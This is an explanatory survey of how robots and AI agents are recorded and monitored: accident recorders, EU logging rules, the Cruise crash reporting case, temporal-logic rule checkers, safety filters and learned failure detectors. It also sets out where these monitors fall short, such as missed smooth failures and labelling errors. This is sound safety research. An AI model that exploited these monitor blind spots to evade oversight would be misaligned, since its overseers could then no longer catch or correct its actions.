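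The draft is a weak safeguard in two respects. The only mandatory fields for operational data are the robot's clock reading and a checksum, so a recorder could comply while storing nothing about what the robot did. The draft also specifies that the checksum, a short number computed from the record to detect errors, is non-cryptographic. It would reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately altered a record could compute a matching checksum. Digital signatures would make this much harder.

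The reasons for a robot's decisions are difficult to record in today's robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) described a recorder that would store the internal states of a separate ethical reasoning component, so that investigators could find out exactly why a robot made a wrong decision. A vision-language-action model usually has no such component. A recorder can store the model's inputs, outputs and perhaps some activations, but investigators would have to work out the reason themselves.

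IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, sets out separate levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. A system that explains itself in simple language can therefore rate well for users but poorly for an investigator who needs the raw data.

### A staged accident

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box by staging an accident in Bristol in February 2024. Volunteers played warehouse staff, and one of them, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton that helps with lifting. In the story, Paul scuffles with a co-worker, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then keeps working alone, and a box drops on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the events or the script, inspected the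 scene, interviewed the participants and read the log.

The recorder stored 12 values once a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow joint. At the time of Paul's accident, all of them dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it. The log also settled a disagreement in Paul's favour, since the manager suspected that he had been too upset to control the machine, while he insisted that it had stopped responding.

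The scuffle was harder to resolve. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his co-worker. But a fault had kept the recorder from capturing muscle sensor data that day, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. The readings were also a second apart, so the log could have missed a quick shove. The investigators' recommendations included an alarm to tell the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

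This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one staged event, no comparison team worked without the log, and the recorder's developers ran the test. A power cut is also much easier to recognise in a log than a learned policy's mistake.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). This category covers AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in certain regulated products. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring in use. The article does not prescribe sensor streams or sampling rates, and it gives a detailed minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

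According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

An amending law in force since July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also moved machinery into the group of products, such as cars, to which the act's logging rules do not apply directly. As a result, the logging duty will apply to a software agent that screens job applicants before it applies to most robots. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements for machines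 into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the practical effect will depend on the content of those requirements.

The machinery law has its own recording rules, which apply from 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets two retention periods:

- Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use, for five years after each upload.
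- Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. This data must be kept for one year.

Machines must also collect evidence of any change to their software, legitimate or not. This evidence would help an investigator who suspects that someone replaced the policy after an accident.

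These rules require much less than a flight recorder for robots. The one-year rule covers safety systems, such as software that stops an arm when a person comes near, but not necessarily the policy that moves the arm. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so the rule may or may not cover a neural network that stops learning before it goes on sale. Both logs are kept only to show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured person gets no right to see them.

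The regulation also excludes cars, which have their own rules, and many household appliances. A robot vacuum cleaner probably counts as an appliance, but it is less certain whether a humanoid that does housework would. Technical standards could fill in some of the detail, but those on humanoid robots' data were still being prepared in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

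### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, so the car dragged her underneath it for about six metres.

The robotaxi's cameras recorded the dragging, and Cruise employees knew about it when they met officials the next day. They played a video but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had meant to rely on the video to show it, and that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise's written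 report to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. According to Or, the state had determined that the vehicles posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The recording was good enough to show what had happened, so a better recorder would not have prevented this. The problem was that the company under investigation controlled the evidence and chose how to present it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds the same dependence across AI investigations, where outsiders often need the provider's voluntary cooperation to obtain lasting evidence. Digital signatures would not solve this either, because they can show that a file is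 unaltered but not that officials have seen all of it.

A more direct remedy is to give investigators a right to the complete file and to penalise misleading answers. The EU's amending law moves in this direction for systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office, which can order companies to retain data and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to its requests.

### Recording people at home

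The more complete a household robot's log is, the more it resembles a video recording of the home. The buyer may have agreed to being recorded, but visitors and children probably have not.

In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that contract workers labelling images from Roomba robot vacuum cleaners to help train AI had shared some of them in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The robots were development versions, and their maker, iRobot, said that the people testing them had agreed to the recording. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars with each other. In both cases, the people who shared the recordings had access to them through their work, so encryption against outside hackers would not have prevented the leaks.

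Some remedies reduce what the robot stores. It can process video on board and delete it within minutes, blur faces before saving, or keep only a list of objects and their positions. The list is the most private option but the least useful after an accident. If the robot failed to detect a child on the floor, the list will omit the child too, and only the original images can reveal the mistake. Blurring faces removes less useful evidence, because an investigator usually needs to know where a person's hands were, not who the person was.

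Other remedies keep the images but restrict who can see them. The robot could encrypt its video so that neither the household nor the manufacturer can open it without the other's key, and it could log every access. But either could then block an investigation by withholding its key, for instance after the robot injures a visitor, so a court or regulator would need a way to open the video without their cooperation.

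## Checking actions against written rules

A log of a robot's distance to the nearest person helps investigators after an accident. A program can also check the same measurements against a written rule as they arrive, which engineers call *runtime verification*. This works well for a minimum distance or a speed limit, but much less well for the instructions a parent might give a household robot.

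### Rules that a program can check

The rule "Keep away from people" is too vague for a program to check, because it leaves open how far away the robot must stay and whether it may briefly pass closer. A formal language gives each rule exactly one meaning. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is one such language, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example □(red_light → stop), which means that at every step, if the light is red, the agent stops.

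Robots also need rules about measured quantities and seconds, which *signal temporal logic* (STL) provides. Let d be the distance in metres from the warehouse robot to the nearest person, and v its speed in metres per second. Two useful rules are

G (d ≥ 0.5)

G (enter → F[0,1] (v < 0.25)).

G means "always", so the first rule requires the robot to stay at least 0.5 m from everyone. F[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". The second rule therefore requires the robot to slow below 0.25 m/s within a second of a person entering its zone.

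To check the second rule, the monitor keeps a list of deadlines. If someone enters at 12.0 seconds, the robot has until 13.0 to slow down. If it does, the monitor deletes the deadline; otherwise, it reports a violation. At 12.4 seconds, with the robot still at 0.6 m/s, the rule is neither satisfied nor broken yet. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to score such unfinished runs.

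The second rule also has a loophole. A robot that slows to 0.2 m/s for an instant obeys the rule, even if it speeds up again while the person is still in the zone. The author probably meant that the robot should stay slow until the person leaves, and has to write that into the rule.

### How close a run came to breaking a rule

A yes-or-no verdict treats a robot that passes a person at 0.51 m the same as one that stays five metres away. STL therefore also has a *robustness score*, which measures by how much a run satisfied or violated a rule. For "always", the score is the smallest margin at any moment. If the robot's distances were 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m, the score for the first rule is

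ρ = min(1.2 − 0.5, 0.8 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.5) = min(0.7, 0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 m.

The robot kept the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. A negative score would mean a violation, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a score of exactly zero is inconclusive. For "eventually", the score is the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold once. If the robot's speeds in the second after someone enters are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 m/s, the margins below 0.25 m/s are −0.95, −0.35 and 0.05, and the score is 0.05 m/s.

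The score is useful during a run because it can fall before anything goes wrong. A monitor that sounds an alarm at 0.2 m would have done so at the third measurement, while the robot was still obeying the rule.

But the score covers only the moments that the sensors captured. The warehouse robot can move 24 centimetres between camera frames, so a margin of 10 centimetres doesn't rule out a violation in between. Scores for different rules are also hard to combine, because a margin of 0.1 m and one of 0.05 m/s have different units, and someone has to decide how to weigh distance against speed.

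### Predicting violations by software agents

Written rules suit software agents because an agent's tool calls form a list of separate events. *VIGIL* (2026) checks these calls against rules about their order and history, which a check on each call alone cannot express. For example, a company might forbid an agent from sending external email after it has opened the customer database.

A simpler option is to give a language model the log and ask whether the agent broke any rules. Alamdari and colleagues found that this works poorly when the relevant events are far apart. When they asked models whether event B had followed event A, smaller models' accuracy began to fall at a gap of about ten steps. Frontier models could answer this question but showed a similar decline on more complex rules.

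Alamdari and colleagues therefore have a language model label each step, for instance as "package 1 delivered", and an ordinary program apply the LTL rule to the labels. Even small labelling models did better this way than the largest models did as judges. The largest included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken, so the advantage may have shrunk. The same program, given perfect labels, also produced the correct answers used for scoring, which may have favoured the method somewhat.

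Their monitor can also act before a violation. At each step, it samples several versions of what the agent might do next and estimates, for each rule, the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If this exceeds a set threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It draws five alternative outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder of the endangered rule to the agent's prompt.
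- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this on delivery planning, cooking and science experiments, all simulated in text. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations, and task performance did not drop significantly.

This would be harder for a robot, because the sampled futures contain only the agent's own outputs, with no new input from the environment. That may be enough for a plan in text, but a forecast for a robot arm has to include what happens to a cup when the gripper touches it.

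### Replacing an unsafe action

Instead of reporting a violation, a *safety filter* changes the action before the robot carries it out. If the policy proposes action a, the filter executes the nearest permitted action,

ã = argmin ‖u − a‖², over all permitted actions u.

If action a is permitted, the robot performs it. Otherwise, the robot performs the most similar permitted action, such as moving in the same direction more slowly.

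The filter needs to know which actions are permitted, and a *control barrier function* is a common way to define this. Engineers choose a function h of the state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the distance rule, h = d − 0.5. An action u is permitted if

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the action changes h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the robot may approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach, and at the boundary it may not get any closer. A robot that starts in the safe region then never leaves it.

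Suppose that α(h) = kh with k = 1 per second, and that the person stands still. At distances of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m, the robot may approach at no more than 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing 1.2 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robot at a distance of 1.7 m. With k = 2, the robot could keep its full speed until 1.1 m, but it would have to brake at 2.4 m/s², and the warehouse robot can brake at only 1.6 m/s². The guarantee therefore also depends on an accurate model of what the robot can do. If the person walks towards the robot, the robot may have to back away to satisfy the condition.

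*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds such a filter to a vision-language-action model. A separate vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, a detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position and size. The software then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in an ellipsoid each and keeps the two ellipsoids apart. The filtering step itself takes about a third of a millisecond.

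In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the way, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17% to 69%, or from 19% to 78% when the gripper could move but not rotate. The robot also completed more tasks on average, partly because it knocked things over less often. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. The remaining collisions happened mostly because these conditions failed. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the clean-up of the depth data made the obstacle too small. The filter also didn't cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow could still hit something.

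A filter can prevent collisions but also keep a robot from completing its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, each time with an obstacle in the direct path. The arm collided in every run without a filter, but had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar kinds of obstacle. However, one of the two policies, π0.5, completed only 5% of its runs with the filter, compared with 30% and 45% on the two tasks without it. The filter had pushed the arm into positions missing from the policy's training examples, and the policy could not recover.

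Huang and colleagues solved much of this problem by retraining the policies on the same number of demonstrations but with more varied paths to the goal. With the filter, the retrained π0.5 policy completed 65% to 90% of its runs. The filter was still needed, though. On the sponge task, the retrained policies without it avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

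### Handing control to a simpler system

*Runtime assurance*, a more drastic approach, pairs a complex controller, such as a learned policy, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a switch transfers control to the simple one when the complex one is about to cause trouble. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, not the neural network. Qin and colleagues trace this idea to the Simplex architecture.

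The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For the warehouse robot, the simple controller might just brake. At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 0.95 m to stop, including a margin. If the switch checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.12 m between checks, so the switch must hand over control as soon as the clear distance drops below 1.07 m. Braking is a good fallback for a slow robot on wheels, but a humanoid in mid-stride or a car in fast traffic needs a more elaborate one.

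Abrupt handovers can also make a machine less useful. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proposes a barrier function that corrects an operator's commands gradually, and compares it with a filter that switches control away from the operator. The tests used a real arm and a bag that spills when lifted. With no filter, the arm always spilled the bag. With the switching filter, it lifted the bag the least, but the filter also allowed very little movement along the table.

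### Rules around the whole robot

In April 2026, Qin and colleagues proposed a separate layer of software that applies rules from the moment a robot plans an action until it finishes. The agent can move the robot only by requesting a named skill, such as "grasp object", whose description lists the required permissions, the risk level and how to undo the action. The layer first checks whether the robot may use this skill here, and then allows, modifies or denies the request, or refers it to a person. For example, it may allow a grasp in simulation but reduce the force when people are nearby. A "watcher" monitors the action while it runs, and a recovery component can retry, retreat or ask for help.

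In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests, compared with 59.5% for fixed rules that took less account of context. Two versions modelled on earlier robot guardrails, which check requests only before the robot starts, did equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose later, such as a person entering the workspace. The layer detected 61.3% of these. The robot carried on unsafely after 22.2% of violations, down from 100%, and recovered from 90.7% of failures.

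These results support the design more than they measure its performance. A random draw, rather than recognition from sensor data, decided whether the watcher detected each violation. The researchers fixed the probability of detection at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the setting. These probabilities average 60%, so the 61.3% detection rate mostly reflects the researchers' choice. The layer rejected no legitimate requests, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden requests, and they expect false rejections in practice. They have not yet tested the layer on a physical robot.

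The layer also relies on the agent requesting skills by name. A vision-language-action model that turns images directly into motions makes no such requests, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that its actions would need checks on speeds and positions.

### What the guarantees depend on

All these methods can provide a proof that a certain kind of violation will not happen, or that it will be reported if it does, which a learned detector cannot. Each proof depends on assumptions. The hardest to satisfy is usually that the software's model of the world is correct, so a barrier function, for example, cannot protect a person the sensors have missed.

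Uncertainty about a known obstacle is easier to handle. A conservative check permits an action only if it satisfies the rules in every state the robot might plausibly be in. Suppose the sensors put a person 0.6 m away, with an error of up to 0.15 m. The margin is 0.1 m at the measured distance but −0.05 m at the worst-case distance of 0.45 m, so the robot must slow down or retreat. Under this check, a robot with poor sensors spends much of its time standing still.

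Software agents have a similar problem with labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's reports of violations are correct if every label is correct. In their tests, language models labelled steps with 77% to 99% accuracy. If a labeller is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 40 labels in a row right only 45% of the time. A monitor can also miss errors that do not appear in the data it receives. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a monitor for timing rules could not detect an error in the content of a command, but a second monitor did.

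Checking actions against rules also depends on someone having written the right rule. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested whether speed-limit violations predict task failure for three robot policies in simulation. The measure was *AUROC*, the chance that a monitor scores a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three policies' results were 0.41, 0.52 and 0.69. In many failed runs, the robot's motions were physically acceptable but did not accomplish the task. Speed limits still reduce the harm from a collision, but they are a poor way to detect that a robot is doing the wrong thing.

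### "Where a child can reach"

Suppose a parent hands a household robot a kitchen knife and tells it not to put it where a child can reach. A person understands this at once. An engineer might write

G (put_down_knife → z ≥ 1.4),

where z is the height of the surface in metres. A shelf at 1.5 m gets a robustness score of 0.1 m, and the score stays the same if there is a chair under the shelf. The rule also forbids a low drawer with a childproof latch, which may be the safest place in the kitchen.

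Adding more conditions helps only up to a point. What a child can reach depends on the child's age, what they can climb and whether an adult is in the room. It can also change if someone moves the chair after the robot has left. The parent presumably also meant the instruction to cover medicine and matches. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a vaguely worded requirement can be difficult to express as a formula, and that any formula reflects choices about whose interests to prioritise.

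One response is to have a language model interpret the norm and a program enforce that interpretation. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a protected language model to turn general safety rules into LTL formulas for the robot's current surroundings, and checks the robot's plan against them. According to Qin and colleagues, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. But RoboGuard checks plans before the robot acts, so it can miss mistakes made in carrying out a sound plan, such as leaving a knife too close to the edge of a counter.

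Other researchers have extended barrier functions beyond simple distances. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work on filters for "semantic" constraints, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. Such a filter might keep a full cup away from a laptop. The barrier function for the bag that spills goes further because the robot learned it from data, so nobody had to write a formula for spilling. In both cases, the mathematics is only as reliable as a model's judgement of what is dangerous. A vision-language model could likewise judge whether a child can reach a shelf, but proving that the robot obeys this judgement would not show that the judgement is right.

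For now, the more dependable option is to replace the norm with a narrower rule that a program can check, such as "put knives only in the latched drawer". The robot then can't leave a knife on the counter for a parent who is cooking, but that loss is tolerable. The rule also doesn't cover dangerous objects that nobody listed, such as a button battery that the robot finds on the floor and puts on a low table.

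## Detecting failures from sensors, activations, actions and video

Learned detectors compute a score that should rise when a robot's run starts to go wrong. Developers train them on recordings of earlier runs instead of writing a rule for every possible failure, which would be impossible even for a task like fetching a cup.

Suppose the household robot closes its gripper just beside the blue cup and then carries nothing across the room. The camera image is unusual for this stage of the task because the cup is still on the table. The policy's activations may differ from those in successful runs, and its motion plans may begin to contradict each other. A vision-language model may detect from the video that the gripper is empty. Any of these signals could reveal the failure, but each misses some failures, and they differ in speed and in the data developers need.

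### Novelty in the sensor input

A *novelty detector* learns from successful runs and measures how much the current situation differs from them. Developers therefore don't have to collect failures, which are expensive to stage on a real robot.

Researchers often compare new methods with two novelty detectors from 2025, FIPER and FAIL-Detect. FIPER examines observations with two neural networks. The first has fixed, random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. Developers train the second to reproduce these numbers for observations from successful runs. It does this well for similar observations and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the two outputs measures novelty. FAIL-Detect trains a network to model the distribution of data from successful runs and gives improbable data a high novelty score.

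Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, track the objects as well as the robot. Their software outlines the relevant objects in each video frame and places a grid of points on each outline. A *normalising flow*, a network that transforms a complicated distribution into a simple bell-shaped one, then estimates how probable the recent path x of these points would be in a successful run. The estimate depends on conditions c, which are the task and the robot's joint angles, gripper and position. The score is

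−log p(x | c).

With natural logarithms, a path that is a thousand times less probable scores about 7 points higher. If the arm moves away while the points on the cup stay still, each may be ordinary on its own, but the combination is improbable.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on three simulated faults: a gripper that stays open, a gripper that loses its friction so that the object slips, and an arm that heads for the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. Their detector did better than every alternative on all three, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the open gripper. FAIL-Detect scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.66 on the three faults. On a real robot, the new detector responded within 100 milliseconds. But it learned from 50 demonstrations of each task and uses a separate threshold for each task, so it may not work for a task that nobody has demonstrated.

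The deeper problem with using novelty to detect failure is that an unfamiliar run can still succeed. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured how much the observations differed from familiar ones caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run. They detected the *distribution shift*, the difference between training and current conditions, but could not distinguish runs where the policy coped with it from runs where it failed.

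### Failure in the policy's activations

A vision-language-action model computes thousands of activations to produce each motion, and a monitor can reuse them with almost no extra computation. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted the activations of one such model, π0-FAST, and found that activations from failing runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task. In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

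Their detector, SAFE, is a small network trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks. At each step it takes a list of activations e from the policy's last layer and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The simpler of its two versions adds these numbers up:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where g is the small network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

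Across four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE's AUROC averaged about 0.82 on tasks in its training data and 0.77 to 0.78 on other tasks, where the best alternative reached 0.74. Measures based on the probabilities of the policy's action tokens averaged between 0.48 and 0.62, so the policy's confidence was again a weak signal of failure.

SAFE's training labels contain a systematic error. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the whole run is labelled a failure, so training treats the good grasp as a sign of failure too. People could mark the moment when each run went wrong, but this takes expert time. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector to find that moment using only labels for whole runs.

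They use two penalties. The first compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

L₁ = max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful),

where m is the gap that training aims for. Suppose that the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 in the failed run and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the successful one. The gap between the highest scores is 0.5. With m = 1, the penalty is 0.5, and training pushes the two peaks further apart. It leaves the carrot's good grasp alone, because only the peak counts.

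The second penalty treats the sharpest rise in score within the failed run, here from 0.2 to 0.7, as the start of the failure. The average score from that point on should exceed the average before it by a target margin, here 0.5. In the example the averages are 0.75 and 0.15, a difference of 0.6, so there is no penalty.

With the OpenVLA policy, the first penalty alone gave a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, the second alone 57.9% and both together 84.3%. The second performs poorly alone because the sharpest rise in the scores is not very informative until the first penalty has shaped them. On a real arm, Park and colleagues' detector reached 91% and 97% on two sets of unseen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for the simpler version of SAFE. SAFE was slightly better on one set of familiar tasks.

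These figures depend on thresholds that allow many false alarms, however. Park and colleagues averaged their results over settings meant to keep false alarms to 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs. A household robot that completes 50 errands a day could raise ten false alarms in that time at the 20% setting.

### Progress in the policy's activations

A detector that uses activations can also be trained without any failed runs. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on successful runs to estimate how much of a task remains. They labelled each moment t of a run of length T with the remaining share, 1 − t/T, which needs no human judgement. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and has only about 2,000 learned parameters.

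During a new run, the monitor compares the estimate with what the clock would suggest. If ẑₜ is the estimated remaining share and μ the average length of a successful run, the score is

sₜ = ẑₜ − (1 − t/μ).

The score is the estimated fraction of the task remaining minus the expected fraction. Suppose fetching the cup takes 40 seconds on average. After 30 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. But the gripper missed the cup, and the activations still resemble those from second 16 of a normal run, when 60% remained. The score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, and an alarm sounds if the threshold is below that. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which never triggers an alarm.

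Under this formula, the expected remainder after 60 seconds is 1 − 60/40 = −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe correctly estimates that nothing remains. A slow but successful run can therefore cause a false alarm, and a failed run that continues until the time limit gets a high score almost regardless of what the probe has learned. Some of the probe's success at identifying failed runs may therefore be due to elapsed time.

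The activations seem to contain information about progress. On successful runs, the probe explained 83% of the variation in remaining progress. A similar probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that the robot policy π0.5 is based on, explained 69%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that learning to predict actions makes a network's activations more informative about success and failure.

### Disagreement between successive motion plans

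Many policies plan further ahead than they act. A policy might plan two seconds of motion, carry out the first second and make a new two-second plan. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same second. When a run is going well, the two halves should largely agree.

Comparing only two plans would be misleading, because the policy draws its plans at random. If it can pass the cereal box on either side, one plan may go left and the next right without anything being wrong. Sentinel, the monitor built by Agia and colleagues, therefore samples many plans each time and compares the two groups. If half of the old plans and half of the new ones go left, the distance between the distributions is close to zero. If nearly all the old plans go left and nearly all the new ones go right, it is large. Sentinel adds these distances over the run:

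ηₜ = D(plans 0, plans 1) + D(plans 1, plans 2) + …,

where D is a statistical distance computed on the stretch of time that both groups cover. The total captures both a few abrupt reversals and a slight jitter that never stops. The alarm threshold is the total that 95% of successful runs stay below.

On the unfamiliar boxes, this check caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in only 7% of successful runs, whereas the novelty detectors raised them in every successful run. But the check can miss failures in which the policy commits firmly to the wrong plan and acts smoothly, as when a robot moves its empty gripper steadily across the room. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of failures.

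The method has also worked less well on newer policies. Agia and colleagues sampled 256 plans from diffusion policies, which are small enough to generate many plans at once. Gu and colleagues could sample only ten from their much larger models. On familiar tasks, the AUROC was 0.83 for π0-FAST but 0.47 for the related π0, slightly worse than guessing. OpenVLA plans only one step at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. The smaller samples may explain part of the decline, but larger ones would slow the robot further.

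### Judging progress from video

To catch smooth failures, Sentinel adds a vision-language model, which was GPT-4o in most of the tests. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the run as failing or not. The time limit helps it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure.

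With both parts running, Sentinel caught 93% of the smooth failures, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The video model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency. That is reasonable for a robot that stands still, but 14 seconds may be too long when a robot confidently does the wrong thing, such as putting a knife in a toy box.

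More specialised models are faster. Robometer, which has 4 billion parameters, learned to estimate progress and success from a large collection of robot videos, including failures, and takes about half a second per check. Guardian, much like the evaluator in Thea, compares images from before and after a subtask to check whether it succeeded, so it can detect a missed grasp only once the attempt is over.

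Video models can also miss the failures they are supposed to catch. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 on their three faults. The models did well when the gripper stayed open, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.91, but scored between 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing, when the arm moved smoothly towards the wrong compartment. Newer models may do better, but these results give reason to doubt that a general-purpose model will notice a smooth movement to the wrong place.

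Park and colleagues also compared their detector with a smaller video model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The video model reached a balanced accuracy of 71% and took 2.3 seconds per step, while their detector reached 84% in about a millisecond. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the video model, because one frame judged as failing was enough to classify the whole run as a failure.

### Ten detectors on the same runs

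Bhardwaj and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these signals. They ran π0.5 on six simulated tasks and tested the detectors on 600 runs, half of which had failed. They marked by hand when each failure began. To test the detectors on unseen tasks, they trained each one on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations.

In the table, the first AUROC in each pair measures how well the detector separates failed runs from successful ones. The second measures how well it separates moments after a failure has begun from normal moments.

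| Detector | Signal | Trained on failures | Time per check (ms) | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Images | No | 7.3 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| FIPER, observation part | Images | No | 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations | No | 0.17 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Activations | Yes | 0.12 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
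| SAFE, LSTM version | Activations | Yes | 0.18 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.026 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| FIPER, action part | Planned actions | No | 1.1 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Sentinel's plan comparison | Planned actions | No | 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Robometer, as released | Video | Yes | 550 | 0.78 / 0.67 | Not tested |
| Robometer, retrained | Video | Yes | 550 | 0.92 / 0.83 | Not tested |

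The three novelty detectors fall from about 0.9 to about 0.65 on unseen tasks, presumably because a new task looks novel whether or not the run is going well. One of the three uses the same activations as SAFE and the progress probe, which both stay near 0.9, so access to the policy's internals is not enough by itself. SAFE and the progress probe learned to recognise failure and progress, which different tasks have in common, instead of familiarity.

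The abstract describes the progress probe as competitive with or better than video models and methods that need failure data. The simulated results support "competitive" for whole runs. On all tasks, the probe is slightly behind SAFE and the retrained Robometer, and on unseen tasks it matches the better version of SAFE. It is clearly worse than that version at identifying the moments after a failure has begun. The AUROC of 0.788 given in the introduction is the probe's score for identifying those moments, and its AUROC for whole runs is 0.909.

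The probe is about 20,000 times faster than Robometer, which matters for a moving robot. Its fivefold speed advantage over SAFE is hardly important, because both take a tiny fraction of the time the policy needs to choose a motion. The 0.40 milliseconds for Sentinel's plan comparison evidently leave out the time to generate the extra plans. In another test, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured 224 milliseconds for the whole procedure, compared with 67 for the policy alone.

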